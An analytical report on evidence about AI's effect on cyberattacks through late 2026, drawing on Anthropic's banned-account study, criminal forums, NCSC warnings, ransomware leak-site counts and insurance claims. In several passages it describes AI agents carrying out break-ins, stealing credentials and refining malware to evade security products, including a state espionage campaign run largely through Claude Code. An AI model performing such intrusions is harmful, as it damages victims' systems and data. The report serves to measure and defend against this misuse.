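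That measure is imperfect. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* reports that some vendors announce a flaw before it gets a CVE identifier, so attackers can exploit it between the two dates without having a true zero-day. The count for early 2026 may also still rise, because some zero-day attacks take months to discover.

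## What do attackers use AI for?

Attackers mostly use AI to write malware, evade security software, deceive people and search for existing weaknesses. Little of the evidence involves new exploits. It comes from AI companies, criminal forums, published incident reports and government agencies, and each source misses much of what attackers do.

### The accounts Anthropic banned

An AI company can read its users' requests, which an investigator called in after a break-in usually can't see. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) used this access to study the 832 accounts described earlier, which Anthropic banned over the year to March 2026. They summarised what each account had done and matched it to techniques in the ATT&CK catalogue, producing 13,873 observations. The median account had used AI for 16 different techniques.

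| Use of AI | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67% |
| Disguising files or code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a victim's computer | 56% |
| Weakening a victim's defences | 55% |
| Moving through a victim's network | 6.5% |

Attackers often install malware after getting in with a password or through a flaw, so the 67% doesn't mean that two-thirds of these users were writing exploits.

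Few of these attackers used AI for the later steps of an attack. Gaining higher privileges, moving through the network, taking data out and doing the final damage together made up 8.7% of the observations. AISI's tests showed that models could do much of this work by spring 2026, so attackers were using AI for less than it could do.

Attackers' use of AI changed slightly between the first and second halves of the year. Looking for accounts inside a network rose 8.9% and automated copying of stolen data rose 6.2%, while phishing fell 8.6% and building malware and other tools fell 12%. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) describes this as a move from getting into systems towards working inside them. The most common techniques stayed much the same, but if the trend continues, AI will help criminals who enter with a password as much as those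 who use an exploit.

Anthropic also reports a much larger change, a rise from 33% to 56% in the share of accounts that it rated as medium risk or higher. The rating, out of 100, adds up points for how threatening the user seems, how much the model contributed and how much damage was done or possible. A high score therefore doesn't mean that an attack succeeded. Guru and colleagues say that better detection may explain part of the rise. Scores averaged 46.8, so if many accounts were close to the line between low and medium risk, a modest change in behaviour could also have moved many of them across it.

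Anthropic can see only how its own models are used, so it loses track of criminals who switch to open-weight models. Its records also omit criminals it never catches, and they don't show what users would have done without AI, which the diversion ratio depends on.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

One user in Anthropic's data received the maximum score of 100. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to spy on targets around the world. According to Guru and colleagues, the group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

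The group connected the model to freely available security-testing tools and built software that moved the attack from one step to the next. The model ran commands, exploited flaws, stole login details and selected which data to collect. People stepped in only at a few important moments.

The group used 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk users used at least as many. The group stood out because AI did the work of a human operator for most of the attack.

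Spies probably gain more from this than most criminals do. An intelligence service with a fixed number of trained operators and a long list of targets can attack more of them. Some of the victims might have been attacked anyway, later and more slowly, but Anthropic's account doesn't show how many.

### What criminals say to each other

Criminals also discuss AI among themselves. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, used a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts and chat messages from the cybercrime underground, spanning more than 15 years. They describe two possible futures. In the milder one, "vibercrime", chatbots that write code let in more beginners but leave the business of cybercrime largely unchanged. In the more serious one, the "stand-alone complex", one person can buy a package that does the work of a whole gang.

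Researchers have so far found little sign that AI has increased real cyber harm or changed how attackers get in. Criminals were interested in AI, but most of those who used it to program were already skilled. They used it to check errors and look up commands, much as other programmers do. Beginners got little from it because they could already copy other people's scripts and exploits.

If a criminal can copy a working exploit for free, AI can't make it much cheaper. AI helps only when no good exploit for a flaw is circulating, or when someone has to adapt an old exploit to a new target. The work-averse attackers that Allodi and colleagues describe have little need for new or adapted exploits.

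Hughes and colleagues found that AI had the largest effects in schemes that were already highly automated and earned little per victim. These included manipulating search results to earn advertising money, running fake social media accounts and some romance scams. They argue that the hard part of growing many criminal businesses is dull work such as administration, customer management and getting the money out. Herley made a similar point about money mules, the people who move stolen money for criminals. AI that answers messages may therefore increase fraud more than AI that writes exploits.

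They also doubt that criminal chatbots, sold as hacking tutors without safety limits, bring in many newcomers. People learn to hack partly for the company and status of a forum, which a chatbot can't provide. Most users preferred ordinary commercial models, and the safeguards on those models held some of them back.

Forum posts leave out many of the attackers who matter most. The study excluded organised crime groups and states by design. Its evidence also predates autumn 2026, when ready-made AI hacking tools spread widely.

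Guru and colleagues are less reassuring about beginners. In the second half of their study, more users of low and middling skill asked for help with live attacks. The least skilled accounts used about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20, a small gap for people of very different ability. Both findings could be right, because forums include everybody who tried a chatbot and lost interest, whereas Anthropic's sample consists of people who used its model enough to get banned and leave a detailed record. Four in five of them used Claude Code, which does the work itself. In RAND's experiments, beginners gained a little from AI advice, while Claude Code completed the same exercises by itself, which suggests that the difference between giving advice and doing the work matters a great deal.

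### Lists of published attacks

The most complete public list of attacks involving AI is *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a website run by Daniel Miessler, who writes a newsletter on security and AI. By 17 November 2026 it listed 289 attacks since the start of 2023 that a company, a government or the press had reported. It marks 146 as confirmed, meaning someone with direct evidence, such as the AI company or the victim, said the attacker used AI. Another 110 have strong evidence of AI use, such as code that looks machine-written, and 33 are only suspected.

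| Year | Reported attacks | AI did some of the attack work itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

In the remaining cases, AI only assisted a person. It did more in 92 attacks, of which the website classes 25 as fully autonomous and 67 as partly autonomous.

AI made it easier to deceive people before it made it easier to exploit software flaws, which played little part in the early entries. All five entries from 2023 involved faked voices or faces, as did at least ten of the 27 from 2024, including calls that imitated the chief executives of large companies.

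The share probably did rise, since Anthropic and the British government describe the same change, but the size of the jump from 16% to 45% is less certain. Companies and journalists are more likely to write about an attack that AI carried out than one in which it helped with a small task, such as correcting the attacker's spelling. Only 57 of the 289 attacks were reported by two or more independent publishers. The list also leaves out attacks that didn't involve AI, so the 45% isn't a share of all attacks. Verizon counted more than 22,000 breaches in a single year, and for most breaches nobody knows whether the attacker used AI.

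By CrowdStrike's own count, AI-enabled attacks nearly doubled in a year, according to *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* (Palmer, 2026). The number of reports on Miessler's list tripled between 2024 and 2025. The two counts would differ even if both were accurate, because CrowdStrike relies on what it sees itself and Miessler on what others choose to publish.

*Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026) counts 154 open-source programs that let AI models carry out attacks. Attackers have used 14 of them in real operations, and seven are linked to confirmed breaches. As with software flaws, attackers use only a small share of the tools available.

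### What governments reported in late 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents in which attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets an AI model plan and carry out the steps of an attack. Security professionals originally built these programs to test their clients' defences. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency's view that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The programs also gave attackers only techniques that a typical attacker could already use.

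According to the NCSC, AI hacking frameworks work faster and search more thoroughly than a person, adjust at once when an attempt fails, and cost little to run against many targets. Attackers pair these frameworks with cheap open-weight models or buy access to commercial ones from illegal resellers.

In the models described earlier, faster attacks give defenders less time to install a fix, a thorough search is more likely to find the one weakness that everybody forgot, and low cost makes some attacks scalable in Herley's sense.

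The frameworks are noisy, so they are easy to detect. This agrees with the laboratory tests, in which newer models had barely improved at avoiding security software. The NCSC warns that future versions may be quieter. For now, companies that watch their networks have an advantage, but most of Murphy and Stone's poorly defended firms don't watch theirs.

The most widely used framework is Artex. It was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it, according to Martin. The developer withdrew the code on 8 October, but other people already had copies. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 control panels that Artex users had left visible on the internet between June and 24 November, 90% of which first appeared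 after the withdrawal. The number of new panels rose from fewer than ten a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week in the autumn.

These figures don't show how many attackers there are, because many of the panels belong to researchers and professional testers, and a user who changes servers is counted twice. The median panel stayed online for eight days, so many people may have tried the program and given up. Still, about 4,200 panels were online in the last week of the count. Even if only one in 20 belonged to a criminal, a share chosen only for illustration, criminals would have had 210 installations.

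Artex doesn't depend on software flaws. The Hacker News advises defenders to look for automated login attempts, so some operators are using it to guess passwords. The NCSC gives the examples of a forgotten access key and an unprotected connection between programs, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but which AI can now find in minutes. An attacker who finds a key can simply use it. Neither weakness has a CVE identifier, so attacks like these would never appear in the KEV catalogue, even if AI had caused thousands of them.

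Other investigators describe a similar pattern. GAO reports that in June 2026 an attacker used several AI agents to test malicious code against different security products and improve it until it escaped detection. Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes a group, possibly the same attacker, that used agents the same way to do quickly what would have taken a human developer weeks. Sophos later linked the group's operator to ransomware and data theft, and concludes that AI shortens attacks but has not produced new types of attack.

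### Did AI play a part in 84% of ransomware attacks?

CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (October 2026) appears to give much stronger evidence of AI's effect. The 84% figure comes from Semperis, which sells protection for the systems that control logins. Pogorelec's *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families* (2026) reports that Semperis surveyed 1,200 IT and security staff at organisations that had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack.

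Semperis reports in its *Ransomware Risk Report* (2026) that 84% of attacks "weaponized AI in some way". Of the respondents, 40% said they were victims of an AI-based attack, and 44% said the attackers had exploited the organisation's own AI agents or systems. These two figures add up to 84%, so the headline figure probably combines them.

If so, the victim's AI was a target in more than half of the "linked" cases. For example, an attack could count as AI-linked if a criminal with no AI of their own logged in with a stolen password and got a company's AI assistant to hand over confidential files. Such attacks are a problem for companies that give these assistants wide access, but they don't show that AI made the criminals better at hacking.

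The 40% is closer to what most readers would take the headline to mean, but it depends on what victims believe. Staff at a company that has just lost its computers rarely see how the attacker prepared, and they may suspect AI because an email was well written or the attack was fast. In a separate study, two-thirds of ransomware victims said AI had made the attack more effective (Palmer, 2026, *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness*). This is also an impression, since no victim can compare the attack with the same one carried out without AI.

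Investigators' records show much less use of AI. Forty per cent of 1,200 is 480 organisations, while Miessler found only 289 published attacks of any kind involving AI in almost four years. Most attacks never become public, which explains some of the gap. But Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools*, published by the security company Bitdefender in November 2026, three weeks after the 84% headline, describes a ransomware attack in which a person did some of the work and an AI loop did the rest. Bitdefender called it the first such case it had investigated. If AI had been running attacks on 40% of ransomware victims, a company that investigates ransomware should have seen one earlier.

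Both could be accurate if "AI-based" includes any use of AI, such as drafting the first email. The true share might well be high by that definition, but it would be a poor measure of harm, as would the share of attacks that involved a search engine.

The sample is also unusual, so its results may not apply to other organisations. Of the organisations surveyed, 69% had suffered more than one successful attack within a year, and 59% had paid a ransom, compared with 14% of Coalition's ransomware victims and 32% of At-Bay's.

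### Old weaknesses, found faster

Fairly consistent evidence shows that attackers use AI to do familiar things faster and against more targets. Whether that adds victims depends on how long a weakness would otherwise have stayed open and whether someone else would have found it.

Suppose that attackers have the same chance of finding a particular weakness on any day, and need m days on average to find it. If the owner closes it after t days, the chance that an attacker gets there first is

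P = 1 − e^(−t/m)

The table uses invented figures, in which AI cuts the average search from 300 days to 30.

| Owner closes the weakness after | Found first, at 300 days | Found first, at 30 days | Extra break-ins per 100 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 3% | 28% | 25 |
| 60 days | 18% | 86% | 68 |
| 1 year | 70% | Almost 100% | 30 |
| 3 years | 97% | Almost 100% | 3 |

Firms that leave a weakness open for three years gain almost nothing from slow attackers, because somebody eventually finds it. Faster searching mainly makes the attack happen sooner for them. Firms that need a couple of months to fix a weakness are the worst affected, because they no longer close most weaknesses in time. In Verizon's data, the median organisation took 43 days to fix a known flaw completely, so many firms may be in this position.

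Some of the 68 extra break-ins would hit firms that would have been broken into anyway. If 30 of every 100 such firms would have suffered a break-in by another route in the same period, and the two risks are unrelated, about 48 of the 68 are new victims and the diversion ratio is 0.3. The ratio is higher if firms with one weakness tend to have several.

The NCSC's remark about keys that went unnoticed for years suggests expansion. If nobody used a weakness for years, attackers had not reached it, which is how Herley and Murphy and Stone explain why so many vulnerable firms escape attack. A tool that searches thousands of firms at little cost removes some of that protection.

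But someone still has to negotiate the ransom and collect it. A ransomware group without the staff to handle more victims may use Artex only to find easier or richer ones, which moves the harm from one firm to another. The published cases contain too little about payments to show whether AI has let groups handle more victims.

Existing ransomware groups also show little sign of switching from passwords to exploits. In Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), 79% of attacks began with an identity-based approach, such as stolen login details or a deceptive email. But the survey predates the autumn, and an AI agent that tries both passwords and software flaws would increase both kinds of attack without much changing the balance between them.

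Newcomers might account for more of the change. DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026) reports that S-RM, an incident response firm, dealt with 67 ransomware groups in 2025, up from 58 a year earlier. Some of the new names could be people AI helped get started, but others are probably members of old groups that split up. AI is also unlikely to have been the main cause that early, given Kutscher's view that human and organisational failures caused most breaches in 2025.

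In autumn 2026, expansion is the better guess for firms that have basic weaknesses and don't monitor their networks. The same searches reach well-run firms, but the NCSC thinks ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly every attack it saw. The guess about expansion rests on agencies' descriptions and on counts of tools, and nobody has yet compared the firms Artex users attacked with similar firms they left alone.

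## Did attacks and losses rise in 2026?

Ransomware groups named far more victims in 2026 than in 2025, and the increase was largest from July to September. The number of public data breach notices fell in the first half of the year, and criminals seem to have earned less from each ransomware attack. Nobody has yet published a total for 2026 losses.

| Result | Share of attacks that begin with an exploit | Total attacks | Victims | Total losses |
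|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Flat | Flat | The same kinds of firm | Flat |
| Substitution | Up | Flat | The same kinds of firm | Roughly flat |
| Expansion | Usually up | Up | More small firms, and more that had closed the other ways in | Up, but by less than attacks if the new victims are small |
| Larger events | Little change | Little change | Many customers of one supplier | A sudden jump |

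Only a total covering every kind of attack can show whether attacks and losses rose. A count of ransomware alone would rise if card thieves switched to ransomware, even if total crime stayed flat. The share of attacks that use exploits can also stay the same while attacks increase, if AI increases exploit attacks and other attacks, such as password attacks, by the same percentage. Very large events are so rare that one year of data can't show whether they have become more likely.

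### The main counts

Many ransomware groups run leak sites, where they name victims and publish stolen files, and several companies count the names. Stevenson gives the American insurer Travelers' total for the first nine months of 2026. *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports a count by the research firm Comparitech. *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) reports one by GuidePoint Security, which also negotiates with ransomware groups for victims.

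Other series measure different things. The security company Check Point counts attempted attacks, and Gibson (2026) reports the company's October figures in *Risky GenAI use and ransomware see a rise in cyberattacks*. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026) counts the breach notices that organisations file with American states and the federal health department. The Identity Theft Resource Center (ITRC), another American non-profit, keeps its own list of data compromises, which it summarises in *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace* (2026).

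| What the series counts | Source | Period in 2026 | Number | Compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victims named by ransomware groups | Travelers, in Stevenson | January to September | 7,561 | Up about 40% |
| Victims named by ransomware groups | Forescout | January to June | 4,544 | Up 25% |
| Victims named by ransomware groups | Comparitech, in Coker | July to September | 2,627 | Up 61% |
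| Victims named by ransomware groups | GuidePoint, in Hinton | July to September | 2,760 | Up 75% |
| Victims named by ransomware groups | Beazley Security | July to September | 2,798 | Up 66% |
| Attempted attacks per organisation per week | Check Point, in Gibson | October | 2,550 | Up 32% |
| Breach events | Privacy Rights Clearinghouse | January to June | 1,969 | Down 10% |
| Breach notices | Privacy Rights Clearinghouse | January to June | 5,429 | Down 16% |
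| Data compromises | ITRC | January to June | On pace for about 3,600 in the year | About 8% above the 2025 total |

### How far can leak sites be trusted?

Ransomware groups mostly name victims who refuse to pay, since keeping quiet is part of what they sell. If every victim who refuses appears on a leak site and no victim who pays does, then

names posted = attacks × (1 − share of victims who pay)

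Suppose criminals attack 100 firms a year. If 40% pay, leak sites list the 60 that don't. If only 14% pay, the sites list 86, an increase of 43% with no extra attacks. That increase is slightly larger than the whole rise in the Travelers count. The figures are realistic, because the payment rate among Coalition's customers fell slightly more in 2025 than in this example.

Payment rates probably didn't fall that far again in 2026. Nearly 80% of the extortion cases Coveware handled from July to September ended without a payment, according to its report *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026). The share that paid was slightly higher than in the previous quarter, though still close to its historic low.

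Among GuidePoint's clients in negotiations, 9 of 18 paid in the third quarter of 2025 and 6 of 29 paid a year later. If payment rates had fallen this much for all victims, and only those who didn't pay were named on leak sites, the number of victims named per 100 attacks would have risen from 50 to 79. The 75% rise in GuidePoint's leak-site count would then represent only about 11% more attacks. But these payment rates come from small samples, and GuidePoint says its cases tend to be severe.

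Criminals also write these lists, and a group trying to build a reputation has a reason to exaggerate. Comparitech found that only 247 of the 2,627 listed victims, about 9%, had confirmed an attack, though most of the others were probably attacked and have not said so.

The rise also depends on which quarters you compare. The next table combines Travelers' *Q2 2026 Cyber Threat Report* (2026) with three sources for Travelers' data on other quarters: Corvus' *Q3 '25 Travelers Cyber Threat Report* (2025), Corvus' *Q4 '25 Travelers Cyber Threat Report* (2026) and Risk & Insurance's *Ransomware Hits Near-Record Highs as AI Governance Gaps Widen Inside Organizations* (2026). The rounded figures are calculated from the published totals and percentages.

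| Quarter | Names posted, 2025 | Names posted, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | About 2,250 | 2,405 | Up 7% |
| April to June | About 1,490 | 2,274 | Up 53% |
| July to September | 1,658 | About 2,880 | Up 74% |
| October to December | 2,453 | Not yet published | |

Between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, the quarterly count rose by about 1,220 names. Roughly 800 of that increase, or two-thirds, had come by the last quarter of 2025, months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The ransomware group Qilin more than doubled its attacks in that quarter after an aggressive campaign to recruit affiliates. The 53% rise in the spring of 2026 looks large partly because the spring of 2025 was unusually quiet.

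That leaves a smaller increase that fits the timing of the AI models. The third quarter of 2026 was about 17% above the record set at the end of 2025. The pace seems to have continued in October, when Check Point counted 1,063 publicly reported ransomware attacks, the most in its series.

The security company Zscaler, however, counted 7,366 names on leak sites between April 2025 and March 2026, 3% fewer than in the year before (Hinton, 2026, *Ransomware Victim Counts Held Flat. The Stolen Data Didn't*). That period ended before the large increases of spring and summer 2026.

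### Attempts and breach notices

Almost all attempted attacks must fail, because at Check Point's rate of 2,550 a week, the average organisation faces more than 130,000 a year. Many are automated scans for weaknesses, which take attackers almost no effort. October's figure was 32% higher than a year earlier but 9% lower than September's. A rise in scanning fits the NCSC's warning about AI attack tools, but it may produce few extra victims if most of the extra attempts are low-effort and crude.

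Breach notices arrive late. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse counts each breach in the half-year when it was first reported, so its figures for early 2026 include break-ins from 2025 and leave out many from the spring. Only 21 American states publish the notices they receive, and small breaches often fall below state reporting thresholds.

The ITRC, by contrast, recorded 1,029 compromises between April and June, its second-highest quarter ever. The ITRC and Privacy Rights Clearinghouse clearly include different incidents. HIPAA Journal (2026) reports that the ITRC's total of victim notices includes 72.7 million from a breach at the clothing company Under Armour and 29.8 million from one at the music service SoundCloud. Neither is on Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's list of the ten largest breaches for the same months, although both would have ranked near the top.

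Neither count can show whether exploits became a more common way in. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse could not determine the cause of 34% of the breaches in its 2026 data, up from 23% in 2022. This is partly because more states now publish a summary table without the letter sent to victims. But the share with no clear cause has also more than doubled among breaches whose letter is public.

Little seems to have changed for individuals. Edelman reports in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* that Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed American adults in June and September and found no detectable increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. A poll can miss a small rise, though, and ransomware groups mostly attack organisations rather than individuals.

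### One breach, 275 million people

In April 2026, attackers broke into Canvas, a system that schools and universities use to run courses. An extortion group called ShinyHunters claimed responsibility, and in May Canvas's owner, Instructure, paid the attackers to return and destroy the stolen data.

This breach accounts for about 80% of the 343 million people whom Privacy Rights Clearinghouse counts as affected in the first half of 2026. The 275 million figure comes from the attackers, and Instructure has never confirmed it. It entered the public record because one listing in Wisconsin repeated it. Instructure says Canvas has more than 30 million users, about a ninth of the attackers' figure, though former students might explain some of the gap.

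Without that claim, the public record shows almost nothing. More than 8,000 institutions use Canvas, but the breach produced only 15 notices in four states. Just two of them give a number of people, and those add up to about 18,400. An analyst could therefore put the size of the breach at 18,400 or at 275 million, and the choice decides whether the number of people affected rose or fell in 2026:

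| First half of the year | People affected, as reported |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 143 million |
| 2026, with the attackers' figure for Canvas | 343 million |
| 2026, without Canvas | 68 million |

The number of people affected is also a poor guide to loss. Instructure says the attackers took usernames, email addresses, course information and messages, but no passwords, dates of birth or financial details. The 2024 attack on Change Healthcare affected fewer people, 193 million, but interrupted payments to doctors and pharmacies across the United States.

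The "larger events" row of the first table describes breaches like these two. They dominate the Clearinghouse's first-half data in two of the last five years. One happened before the jump in AI hacking ability and the other in the month it began. Two cases can't show a trend, and the Change Healthcare attackers got in with a stolen password.

### What insurers saw

Insurance claims avoid the main weakness of leak sites, which usually leave out victims that pay a ransom. In the first half of 2026, Travelers' leak-site count rose 25%, but it saw no matching rise in ransomware claims. Its policyholders may be better protected than the average victim. Much of the leak-site increase may also have come from victims refusing to pay.

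In the third quarter, however, ransomware incidents reported to Beazley Security rose 38% from the second, and each month had more incidents than any month of the spring. The Travelers, Comparitech and GuidePoint leak-site counts rose between 21% and 27% over the same period. This is the best evidence that ransomware attacks really increased in the summer.

Beazley Security also reports that the share of ransomware cases that began with an exploited flaw doubled from 14% to 28%, while the share that began with stolen passwords fell from 67% to 47%. The next table combines these shares with the rise in incidents, setting the second quarter at 100 cases. The combined figures look less like substitution than the percentages alone do.

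| First way in | April to June | July to September | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaw | 14 | 39 | +25 |
| Stolen password | 67 | 65 | −2 |
| Everything else | 19 | 34 | +15 |
| Total | 100 | 138 | +38 |

If attackers had only switched from passwords to exploits, password cases would have fallen by about 25. They hardly fell, so the diversion ratio appears to be below 0.1, which would make nearly all the exploit cases additional.

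This estimate is fragile. Beazley Security's percentages cover only cases where it could work out how the attackers got in, and it doesn't say how many there were. AI may also have led to more password attacks, which could have hidden a switch to exploits. Some of the change may be a return to normal, since the summer's shares were close to those Beazley Security reported a year earlier.

Many of the summer's exploit cases began on servers that companies run themselves and leave open to the internet, such as those for building software or analysing data. In some cases, the attackers found access keys for the victim's cloud systems and used them to spread the ransomware. An exploit can therefore give attackers a way into cloud systems, which they otherwise reach mostly through people's accounts.

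### Email fraud rose without exploits

The largest rise in Travelers' claims was for business email compromise, and it had nothing to do with software flaws. These claims were 57% higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Travelers attributes much of the increase to attackers stealing session tokens, which keep a user logged in and let attackers into an account without the password or second proof of identity. Kali365, a phishing kit that Travelers tracks, appears to have a control panel written with AI. The kit also uses AI to find emails about payments in a stolen account and to draft replies.

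Travelers suggests that some of these criminals may have been attacking VPN flaws a few months earlier and switched to the kits because the kits worked so well. If so, AI led some attackers away from exploits, the opposite of what would happen if exploits became easier to produce.

Email compromise claims are cheap, so this rise adds less to losses than its size suggests. In Coalition's 2025 mix of claims, 57% more email compromise would raise the total cost by about 4%, or about 12% counting transfer fraud that begins in a hijacked mailbox. A 38% rise in ransomware, the increase Beazley Security saw in a single quarter, would add about 18%.

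Known flaws seem to have caused only a small part of insured losses early in the year. The *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026) from Resilience, another cyber insurer, attributes 7% of the company's incurred losses to them, down from 25% in the second half of 2024, though they were still the largest technical cause. Like the Travelers claims, these figures don't cover the busy summer.

### Criminals earned less from each attack

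Known ransom payments fell 16% to $328 million in the year to March 2026, according to Zscaler, which used Bitcoin records. The number of payments fell by a fifth, to 760. The median payment hardly changed, at about $155,000, but the average rose 5% to $432,000, so a few very large payments made up more of the total.

Later figures from negotiators also suggest that attacks brought in less. In the third quarter of 2025, half of GuidePoint's clients paid, and the average payment was $240,000, or $120,000 per case. A year later the average payment was $321,000, but only a fifth paid, or about $66,000 per case. The average payment Coveware recorded fell 45% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to about $1 million, while the median rose to $400,000, because smaller victims paid more and large companies resisted demands for many millions.

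In the earlier models, lower earnings should make some attacks unprofitable. If attacks rose while earnings per attack fell, the cost of attacking probably fell too. AI is one possible reason. Another is that many groups no longer encrypt their victims' computers, which would save them money even without AI. Coveware describes groups that only steal data and so avoid the slow, costly work of installing ransomware across a network.

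Victims' losses may not fall when ransoms do, because the ransom is only about a fifth of the cost of a ransomware claim. A company that restores its systems from backups can still face lawsuits and regulators over stolen files. Zscaler found that the ten groups that leaked the most data published 896 terabytes in the year it studied, almost four times as much as before.

### Was AI the cause?

Travelers counted 89 active ransomware groups in the second quarter of 2026, a record, and GuidePoint counted 112 in the third. These counts don't necessarily mean there are more criminals. Lauren Winchester, who leads cyber risk services at Travelers, thinks the count mostly reflects groups splitting up and taking new names (Hinton, 2026, *Ransomware Crews Haven't Needed AI To Get In*). In the second quarter, 20 groups appeared for the first time and 21 went quiet.

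Affiliates also move to whoever pays best. The Gentlemen, which first appeared in September 2025, once offered them 90% of each ransom, when rivals typically paid 75% or 80%. In the second quarter of 2026 it named 248 victims, while Qilin's count had fallen from 551 to 303. Without the new group, Qilin would probably have claimed some of those victims.

AI may help create new groups, however, so treating them as a separate cause could understate its effect. Winchester says AI lets experienced criminals quickly rebuild their systems under a new name. Coveware attributes 6% of its third-quarter cases to attackers working alone, but it doesn't say how many of them relied on AI.

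Forescout names geopolitics alongside AI as a main influence on the year. In the pattern it describes, political conflict brings a burst of minor attacks, then a few serious ones, and then ordinary criminals take advantage of the confusion. It links tensions in the Middle East to renewed activity since 2025. Such conflict could raise the number of attempted attacks in many countries at once, as cheaper AI tools would.

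Changes in who buys insurance and what firms detect can raise the reported numbers without any extra crime. Travelers' 57% figure is based on the total number of claims, not claims per policy, but growth in its customer numbers can't explain why email claims rose and ransomware claims didn't.

Some of the year's busiest campaigns relied on deceiving people. Coveware warned senior partners at American law firms that criminals were studying their online profiles and then calling them. It expects most of the country's 100 largest law firms to be affected. GuidePoint links part of the rise in attacks on finance to a similar campaign against private equity firms. AI may have made these approaches more convincing, but easier exploit development played no part in them.

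Breaches involving AI can rise without total breaches rising, because existing attackers may start using AI. Davison (2026), in *AI is driving more breaches, at an average cost of $6m*, reports that breaches in which attackers used AI rose by more than 50%. If attackers used AI in 10 of 100 breaches one year and 15 of 100 the next, AI-enabled breaches would rise by 50% but the total wouldn't change. The $6 million average may also overstate AI's effect on losses, since large companies have bigger losses and may be better at noticing that an attacker used AI.

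Hinton describes a campaign in which one attacker used hundreds of AI agents against servers running PaperCut, a print management program. The agents broke into at least 11 organisations in 26 seconds and reached 395 organisations in 48 countries. A person would have taken far longer to work through that list, so many of those organisations might otherwise have escaped or had time to install a fix. Hinton doesn't say how many of the break-ins led to a loss. In an intrusion that Beazley Security investigated, AI agents used existing techniques to try several flaws until one worked, move through the network and copy sensitive data.

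### A comparison that would help

To isolate the effect of cheaper exploits, an insurer could compare two groups of similar policyholders before and after the models improved. Firms in the first group run software that attackers can reach from the internet, and firms in the second group don't. If A is the number of claims per 1,000 policies in the first group and B the number in the second,

additional claims = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

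The second group shows what would have happened anyway, because new criminal groups, political conflict and better phishing affect both. The claims have to include every way in. Otherwise, attackers who only switched methods would look like new ones. These figures are invented:

| Claims per 1,000 policies | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed firms, attack began with an exploit | 3 | 10 | +7 |
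| Exposed firms, attack began another way | 7 | 6 | −1 |
| Similar firms without exposed software, all attacks | 8 | 10 | +2 |

Claims at the exposed firms rose by 6, but 2 of those would have happened anyway, so cheaper exploits added 4. Other attacks on these firms should have risen by 2, to 9, but fell to 6, so attackers seem to have switched to exploits in 3 cases. That makes the diversion ratio 3/7, or about 0.43. Without the second group for comparison, it would appear to be only 1/7.

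The method fails if criminals short of staff abandon firms in the second group to attack the exposed ones. Claims in the second group would then grow more slowly than they otherwise would, and the estimate of added harm would be too high. The method also measures the effect of easier exploitation whatever its cause, so it doesn't distinguish zero-days found by AI from those found by people. To separate the two, it would help to check whether the rise was larger for software that AI models are good at attacking, and whether it began soon after strong open-weight models came out.

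Insurers that scan their policyholders' systems, as Chubb does, already have much of the information they would need for such a comparison. Mosk made a similar comparison of software makers, but the insurers discussed here have not published one for victims.

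## Who still needs expensive exploits, and where could one cause very large losses?

Insurance claims miss much of the harm that better exploits could do. Espionage rarely produces a claim, and a flaw in software that thousands of firms share may cause no losses for decades and then a huge number of them in one week. These cases are the best argument that gains in exploit writing increase real harm, even if ordinary criminals mostly switch methods.

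In the 1,000-firm example, 250 firms had closed every cheap way in, and cheaper new flaws put all 250 at risk. A ministry with well-run logins is in a similar position, as is a fully updated phone. A criminal who meets good defences can rob somebody else, but an intelligence service that wants one minister's messages can't switch to another victim. It may also pay extra for a method that nobody will notice.

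### Who uses zero-days?

Google counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, up from 78 in 2024 but below the record of 100 in 2023, according to *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026). It could identify a likely user for only 42 of them, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026).

| Likely user | Zero-days | Share of the 42 | Main targets |
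|---|---|---|---|
| Spyware vendors and their customers | 18 | 43% | Phones and browsers |
| State espionage groups | 15 | 36% | Routers, firewalls and other security equipment |
| Criminals | 9 | 21% | Business software |

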